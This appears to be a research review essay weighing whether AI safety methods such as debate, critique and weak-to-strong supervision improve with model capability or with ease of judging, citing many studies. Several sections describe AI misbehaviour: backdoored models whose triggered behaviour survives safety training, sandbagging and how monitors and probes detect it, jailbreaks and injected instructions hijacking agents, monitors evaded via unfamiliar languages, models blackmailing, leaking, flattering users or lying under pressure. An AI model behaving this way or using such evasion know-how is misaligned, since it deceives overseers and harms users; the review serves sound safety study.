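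On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, judging improved with general capability, but debating performance did not change. This is expected because the same model argues both sides, so greater persuasiveness helps both the right answer and the wrong one. Judging also improved on two other sets of questions, but barely on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. In the study's other games, in which a model tries to get past an overseer, the overseer gained more from capability in some games and the model gained more in others.

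The results confirm that general capability predicts how often a judge is right, but viability depends on how often the judge would have been right without the debate. A judge that ignored the debaters and answered TruthfulQA from memory would also improve with capability. The differences in slope between tasks are more informative, because a capability score can't predict how well oversight works on a new task until somebody has measured that task's slope. The asymmetry hypothesis at least offers a reason why slopes might differ.

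The estimates for stronger debaters are also discouraging. Engels and colleagues calculated how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points more capable than the original overseer, using a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing the next, if that helped. Debate had the highest success rate of the four games, 51.7%, but a judge would get 50% by guessing.

### Is the difference in strength enough?

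Several of these results fit the asymmetry hypothesis, but they also follow from the relative version of the capability hypothesis, in which the gain depends on how much stronger one model is than another. Sharma and colleagues found gains only when the judge was stronger than the teacher. Kenton and colleagues found that debate stopped helping on text questions when the judge was as strong as the debaters.

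The relative version has trouble explaining two other results. Gemma 7B was furthest behind the debaters and so should have gained most from them, but it gained nothing. The relative version can easily account for this by requiring the judge to have a minimum ability to follow an argument. Lee and colleagues' dialogue model is a more serious problem, because it improved even though the judge and generator were equally strong. The judge also couldn't have checked answers against its own, as it can on a maths test, because open-ended dialogue has no single final answer.

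*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) provides the most direct test. In its version of debate, a stronger model proposes and defends a solution, a copy of that model acts as a critic that can agree or disagree, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is right. Nothing is hidden from the judge. The baseline is the same procedure without the critic. The score averages the judge's performance on right solutions and on wrong ones, so a judge that accepts every solution does badly.

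| Debater / judge | Task | Debater solves | Judge solves | Difference (points) | Gain from the critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 8.5 | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 8.7 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | 13.2 | −0.2 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Visual puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 31.7 | 15.7 |
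| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Visual puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 50.0 | 14.0 |

The difference in solving ability doesn't predict the gain. Two pairs had almost the same difference, 8.5 and 8.7 points, but only one benefited. Among the coding pairs, the one with the largest difference gained nothing.

Comparing how well the critic and the judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones did predict whether the critic helped. It helped in the three pairs where it was clearly better at this than the judge. The judge also had to check the critic's claims, for example by working through an input that the critic said broke the program. In the two pairs that gained nothing, judges checked much less once a critic had spoken, and summarised its disagreement as if it were testimony.

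This is some of the best evidence that judging skill matters in its own right, but it comes from five pairs. The three that benefited were also the most capable, and Elasky and colleagues acknowledge they can't cleanly separate the critic's advantage in judging from broader differences in capability. A more cautious conclusion is that relative capability predicts debate's success only if researchers measure capability at judging.

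The study counts against the gap reading, because the gap between the critic's own judging and solving did not predict which pairs would benefit. The benefit depended on how the critic compared with the judge, and a gap measured within one model gives no information about that.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. In this setting, debate therefore amounted to critique assistance for a model.

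### Has anyone improved the judge and nothing else?

The cleanest test is to train only the judge, and Khan and colleagues did part of this. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 569 transcripts of debates between people, each labelled with the right answer. It had been a less accurate judge than Claude 2.1, and this training made it equally accurate. Training it to imitate people's reasoning about the debates made it less accurate.

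They also put a few judged debates in the judge's prompt, which leaves the model unchanged. This raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy as a judge by about 6 points but lowered GPT-3.5's. Kenton and colleagues found no significant improvement from the same technique, so its effect may depend on the task or the model.

These studies use the judge's accuracy to measure whether debate works, so improving the judge improves debate by definition. The results show that a model can become a better judge of debates without becoming larger, which scale alone would not predict. They don't show that a generator would learn more from the better verdicts. Khan and colleagues also did not report retesting GPT-3.5 on other tasks, so the training may also have improved its other abilities.

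*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tests the opposite change, a deliberately weakened judge, and does measure what the generator learns. The judge saw an answer alone, an answer and a critique, or an answer, a critique and a rebuttal. With the weakened judge, each extra turn kept the verdicts closer to the truth during training and made the generator more accurate. A generator trained with the weakened judge and all three turns nearly matched one trained with the standard judge and two turns. The rebuttal gave the standard judge no advantage.

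Debate can therefore partly make up for a weak judge, at least in training. The weakened judge was less accurate at first, but with the rebuttal its accuracy fell no faster than the standard judge's did without it. The researchers suggest that this rate of decline may matter more than the starting level. If so, testing a judge before training begins is a poor way to predict how useful it will be, because the generator gradually learns to produce answers that fool it.

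Training a critic is another way to change the judge without changing the generator. McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that looks for bugs in code written by other models. Elasky and colleagues cite this work as evidence that model-written critiques help people find flaws in code, and note that critics can also invent problems. This supports giving people critiques to help them judge. To separate the hypotheses, though, we would need to compare people using the trained critic with people using an equally capable model without that training.

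*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a comparison. Its generator and critic start as the same model. The generator writes a short biography, the critic names one claim that is probably false, and software checks that claim against Wikipedia. The critic earns a reward if the claim is false, and the generator earns one if the critic fails to find an error.

With Qwen3-8B and eight-sentence biographies, this training raised the share of correct facts from 65% to 89%. Checking every fact during training gave 87% and needed almost six times as many checks. Training on a reward model's overall scores, which don't identify specific flaws, reached only 72%. However, the reward model had no access to Wikipedia, so the comparison doesn't show that identifying a flaw caused the difference.

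Wu and colleagues also report that critics that kept learning worked better than fixed ones. Both kinds start as the same model, so the improvement seems to come from critique training rather than scale. It is hard to credit to better critique alone, though, because the critic and generator train together, and a critic that keeps learning may mainly be keeping up with the generator's changing mistakes.

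If a judge has to be stronger than the generator, none of this will help with the most capable models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) mentions several cases in which feedback from small, specialised verifiers improved a much stronger model in some respect. The asymmetry hypothesis predicts that a small verifier with one narrow skill should be useful, even though it would score lower than the generator on general capability. The missing experiment is to train such a verifier first, retest it on general benchmarks, and only then use it to train a new generator.

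## Do larger models make every safety method work better?

Until someone runs that experiment, we can test the capability hypothesis by looking for a method that gets worse or stays the same with stronger models. The hypothesis is that stronger models make every method work better, so even one such method counts against it.

### Which safety scores rise with capability?

Ren and colleagues ranked their 26 chat models by capability score, ranked them again on each safety benchmark, and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

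| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long passages (used in oversight research) | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Reasoning about sentences written to fool older models | ANLI | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Quality of conversation, as graded by a model | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Graduate-level science (used in oversight research) | GPQA | 0.78 |
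| Quality of conversation, as voted by users | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | BBQ (ambiguous) | −0.37 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Three kinds of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Ethical behaviour in text adventures | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
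| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Ren and colleagues call any correlation below 0.40 low. For comparison, the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at about 0.82.

The high correlations mostly come from tests of what a model knows or can work out, and the low and negative ones from tests of how it behaves. BBQ contains both kinds of question. Its scores correlate with capability at 0.77 on questions that the passage answers, and at −0.37 on questions where the passage doesn't give enough information and the model should say so.

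The most negative correlations are the least surprising. WMDP tests knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and every right answer lowers the safety score. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can help design weapons and GPT-2 can't. A model can also look safe because it is incompetent. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) tested whether attackers could hijack AI agents by planting instructions in the material the agents read. Attacks on the smallest model succeeded 0.1% of the time, but that model completed only 10.2% of its ordinary tasks.

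### Do newer models show the same pattern?

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. It measured capability with GPQA and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. More capable models were better at customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). Capability was almost uncorrelated with resistance to jailbreaks (0.08).

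In one benchmark, models read records of what an agent did and decided whether it was unsafe. Balanced accuracy on this task correlated with MMLU at 0.71 and with GPQA at 0.49. In another benchmark, AgentHarm, the models acted as agents and received harmful tasks. Across 18 models, the correlation between GPQA and safety on AgentHarm was only about 0.1. So capability predicted whether a model could recognise unsafe behaviour much better than it predicted whether the model would avoid it.

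*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) found a similar split between knowledge and honesty. Across 27 models, training compute correlated at 0.87 with factual accuracy but at −0.60 with honesty. Larger models tended to know more but were more willing to state something they believed to be false when a prompt pressured them.

### A high score is not a successful method

These correlations don't directly test the capability hypothesis, which is about how much a method improves a model's results. If a method raises a small model's score from 40 to 60 and a large model's from 80 to 85, scores rise with capability but the benefit falls from 20 points to 5. A method could also help larger models more on a benchmark where they score worse.

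Ren and colleagues found that how closely calibration tracks accuracy depends heavily on how calibration is measured. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, while one that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate model gets the better score. Across chat models, performance on the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone. The Brier score can still work well for comparing two calibration methods on one model, because the model's accuracy then stays about the same.

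Ren and colleagues conclude that the oversight benchmarks QuALITY and GPQA measure general capability, and that many methods tested on them are repackaged ways of raising it. This criticism is fair for methods that only raise a model's own score. But debate experiments use such benchmarks to measure how much a debate helps a judge, and in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, that benefit did not rise with the judge's ability to answer alone.

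So the correlations refute the idea that larger models are safer in every respect. To refute the claim that larger models make every safety method work better, we need studies that compare models of different sizes with and without a given method.

### Can a weak model train a strong one?

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a method that OpenAI hoped might help people supervise models more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. They also trained the same large model on correct answers to find its ceiling. Their measure of success was the share of the gap that the larger model, the student, recovered:

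share recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

| Task | Share recovered | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks with yes-or-no labels | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near 0% with the weakest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the models are close in size | Falls |
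| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Little improvement |

The language tasks fit the capability hypothesis well. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes, even though their training rewarded copying. Burns and colleagues then added a reward for confident predictions, including ones that contradicted the supervisor. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. The same reward made smaller students slightly worse, so the method needs scale.

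In chess, the recovered share can fall even if larger students play no worse. If the supervisor solves 40% of puzzles and the student solves 45%, the recovered share is 25% when the ceiling is 60% and only 12.5% when it is 80%. The larger model has more ability, but training on weak labels doesn't bring it out. Either way, the method doesn't work better with a stronger student.

The result on chatbot answers fits neither hypothesis well. Larger students barely helped, contrary to the capability hypothesis. The task was to choose the better of two answers, so if judging is easier than generating, a weak model's verdicts should have been a fairly good guide. Instead, recovery was the lowest of the three tasks. Burns and colleagues contrast their approach with methods that rely on evaluation being easier than generation, so the asymmetry hypothesis doesn't have to explain this result, but it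 gives no reason why a judging task should be the hardest.

Later work has not found a simple relationship between model size and the gains from weak supervision. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger gains when the weak supervisor and its student were closer in size, but also when the student was larger. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that models trained by weak supervisors still perform worse than models trained on correct answers.

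*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why a supervisor's accuracy may be a poor guide to its usefulness. A student filters out some of its supervisor's errors and absorbs others. A less accurate supervisor can therefore be more useful than a more accurate one if the student filters out the first one's errors and absorbs the second one's, and the best supervisor for one student may not be the best for another. This fits neither hypothesis, because it depends on how the two models' errors combine, which neither general capability nor skill at judging captures.

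Better methods can raise the low recovery on chatbot answers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a 0.5B model to supervise a 4B model on a similar task. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, including one that trained the student to write critiques for its weak supervisor, and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then recovered 97% in five days. Both groups trained the same models, so the improvement came from a better method, not a larger student.

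The agents' best idea also worked on maths and coding. But when the team tried another of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, the improvement was only half a point, which could be noise. They suspect that they failed to draw out Sonnet 4's existing knowledge. The data and training system also differed, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it is a reason not to assume that a method that works on a small model will work even better on a large one.

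### Are larger models harder to attack?

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues attacked models from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters by adding carefully chosen text to their prompts. Most of the models were classifiers, such as spam detectors. Without safety training, size was an unreliable defence. On film reviews, the attack succeeded nearly every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against a 12-billion-parameter model. On spam, a fiftyfold increase in size made one group of models easier to attack successfully, and on a task about word length, size made no difference.

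They then used adversarial training, which repeatedly attacks a model and trains it on the attacks it should have resisted. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computing power. Those that started with an advantage kept it but didn't increase it, so the benefit was roughly proportional at every size.

Adversarial training is a safety method that works on tiny models and doesn't use a model as a judge. The capability hypothesis can explain why larger models learn from fewer examples. It less easily explains a result from Howe and colleagues, who tested models trained on a crude attack that adds random text against a stronger attack. The small models had gained more protection from this training than the large ones.

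Results are also mixed for more recent attacks on chat models. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, found that larger models took much more computing power to break with a sophisticated attack, but were only slightly better protected against ready-made jailbreaks that need little computing power. Part of the increase for the sophisticated attack arises because the attacker has to run a larger model.

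Ehghaghi and colleagues also compared versions of one 8B model at successive stages of training. After the model had learned to imitate good answers, ready-made jailbreaks succeeded on 50% of harmful requests. The success rate rose to 67% after training on preferences between answers, and to 90% after training on tasks with checkable answers. The model's size stayed the same, so size can't explain the increase. Both later stages rely on judging answers, so making answers easy to judge did not protect the model from jailbreaks. Perhaps the judges rewarded helpfulness and correct answers, which made the model less inclined to refuse.

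*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) analysed a public competition to break AI agents and found little consistent link between capability and robustness. GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to attack. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used data from the same competition and found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

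AISI thinks that a developer's effort matters more. It tested two leading systems released six months apart for a jailbreak that would work on a wide range of requests about biological weapons. Finding one took an expert 10 minutes for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one. Developers had meanwhile added more safety training, faster repairs and models that monitor conversations. Those monitors are judges, so the asymmetry hypothesis might explain some of the improvement, but AISI doesn't separate their effect from that of the other changes. It also warns that an attacker can talk to a capable system in a language or code that a weaker monitor doesn't understand. Upgrading the system without upgrading the monitor could then make the combination less safe.

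### Hidden behaviour and written reasoning

In two other areas, researchers have found that safety methods can work less well on larger models. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt, then applied standard safety training. The behaviour remained, and it was most persistent in the largest models.

Retaining a rare instruction through further training may itself be a capability. If so, greater capability worked against the safety method. The verification asymmetry offers a good explanation of why the training failed, since nobody could judge bad behaviour that didn't appear without the trigger. It doesn't explain why the training failed more often in larger models.

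Reading a model's reasoning before trusting its answer is a safety method that works only if the answer depends on that reasoning. Lanham and colleagues (2023) found that larger models' answers depended less on their reasoning on most of the tasks tested. One likely reason is that a larger model can answer an easy question without writing out its reasoning. In a fairer comparison, with questions chosen to be as hard for the larger models as for the smaller ones, the larger models might depend on their reasoning just as much.

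AISI told models to sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, and tried to detect it in two ways. A monitor read the model's answers and reasoning, and a probe, which is a small classifier, checked the model's internal activity for signs of deception. On small models, probes worked well at every level of difficulty, while the monitor became less accurate as tasks got harder. AISI suggests that monitors struggle to tell sandbagging from honest mistakes, which are more common on hard tasks. On a larger model doing a more complicated task, both methods became less accurate. Because the model and the task changed together, the decline can't be attributed to size alone.

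### Do the exceptions fall where the asymmetry hypothesis predicts?

If methods improve with scale because of judging, most of the exceptions should be methods without a judge. Methods that have one should fail mainly where the judge can't check the work.

| Case | Is there a judge? | With larger models | Fits the asymmetry hypothesis? | Fits the capability hypothesis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervision, language tasks | Labels only | Works better | No clear prediction | Yes |
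| Weak supervision, chess | No | Works less well | Yes | No |
| Weak supervision, chatbot answers | Yes | Little improvement | No | No |
| Adversarial training | No | Similar benefit, fewer examples needed | Yes | Partly |
| Removing hidden behaviour | Yes, but it can't see the trigger | Works less well | Partly | No |
| Reading written reasoning | Yes | Reasoning is less informative | Only if checking has become harder | No |

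The language tasks get no clear prediction because judging a yes-or-no answer takes about as much skill as giving one.

The results for chess and adversarial training fit the asymmetry hypothesis, but those for chatbot answers do not. Whether the last two rows fit depends on how generously we interpret the hypothesis. A supporter can reasonably argue that these methods should fail because hidden triggers and uninformative reasoning make checking harder. This matches the earlier point that a judge may lack information the generator has. But like the explanations of the older methods' successes and failures, this one comes after the results are known.

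The capability hypothesis does worse in this table, partly because the table mostly lists suspected exceptions to it. The table shows that larger models don't make every safety method work better, but it doesn't show how common the exceptions are.

The idea that models become safe in the ways their developers train them to be explains several findings better than either hypothesis does. In Wang and colleagues' larger set of 41 models, those with similar capability scores differed in safety depending on who made them. After adjustment for capability, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and more than half in resisting jailbreaks. *The MASK Benchmark* likewise attributes differences in honesty to design decisions and later training. AISI's figures of 10 minutes and seven hours also fit this explanation, as does the 8B model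 that became easier to jailbreak. Knowing the developer's goals might have helped predict these results, whereas knowing the model's size or the ease of judging would not have.

This explanation has a weakness too, because "effort" is as flexible a term as "easy to judge", and we often infer it from the result. A developer's budget for safety work, or the number of hours its testers spend on attacks, would be a better measure, but outsiders rarely know either.

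### Could the exceptions reverse at larger scale?

A supporter of the capability hypothesis can reply that today's exceptions are temporary. The confidence reward in weak-to-strong training harmed small student models but helped large ones, and other methods may start to help only in models larger than any built so far.

Some of the evidence on attacks supports this. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. Attacks became much less successful when the target was more capable than the attacker, so attackers of fixed ability, such as people, may eventually fail. But stronger models were also better attackers, so robustness might improve against people without improving against attackers who have the latest models.

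Howe and colleagues made the reply more precise. At every size they studied, an attacker could keep up with adversarial training by increasing spending more slowly than the defender did. Larger models made attacks more expensive, however, so the defender might eventually come out ahead. A simple formula shows how. Let D be the computing power spent on defence and A the computing power needed to keep an attack equally successful:

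A = k × Dˢ

When s is below 1, the attacker has the advantage as both budgets grow. The model's size affects k. With s = 0.5 and k = 10, the attacker and defender need equal budgets at D = 100, and the attacker needs less than the defender beyond that. If a larger model raises k to 20 without changing s, this point moves to D = 400, so the defender keeps the advantage up to a budget four times as large. A researcher could estimate s and k from models of several sizes, predict this point for a larger model, and then check the prediction.

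Without numbers like these, the reply can't be proven wrong, because its supporters can always wait for a larger model. To make it testable, they would have to specify the method, how much it should help, and the capability score at which it should help that much. They would also have to say whether attackers get stronger models too. Then they would test the next model with and without the method, and count the hypothesis as wrong for that method if the benefit fell short.

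Wang and colleagues came close to this when they added newer models to their study. The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks had shrunk as they added models. Before testing the last batch, they predicted that it would end up between −0.20 and 0.25, with an uncertainty range that excluded the original −0.44. It came out at −0.16, within the predicted interval, but the uncertainty range still included −0.44. The correlation between capability and resisting jailbreaks rose from 0.08 to 0.34. A rise would support the capability hypothesis, but the difference between the two sets of models could be due to chance.
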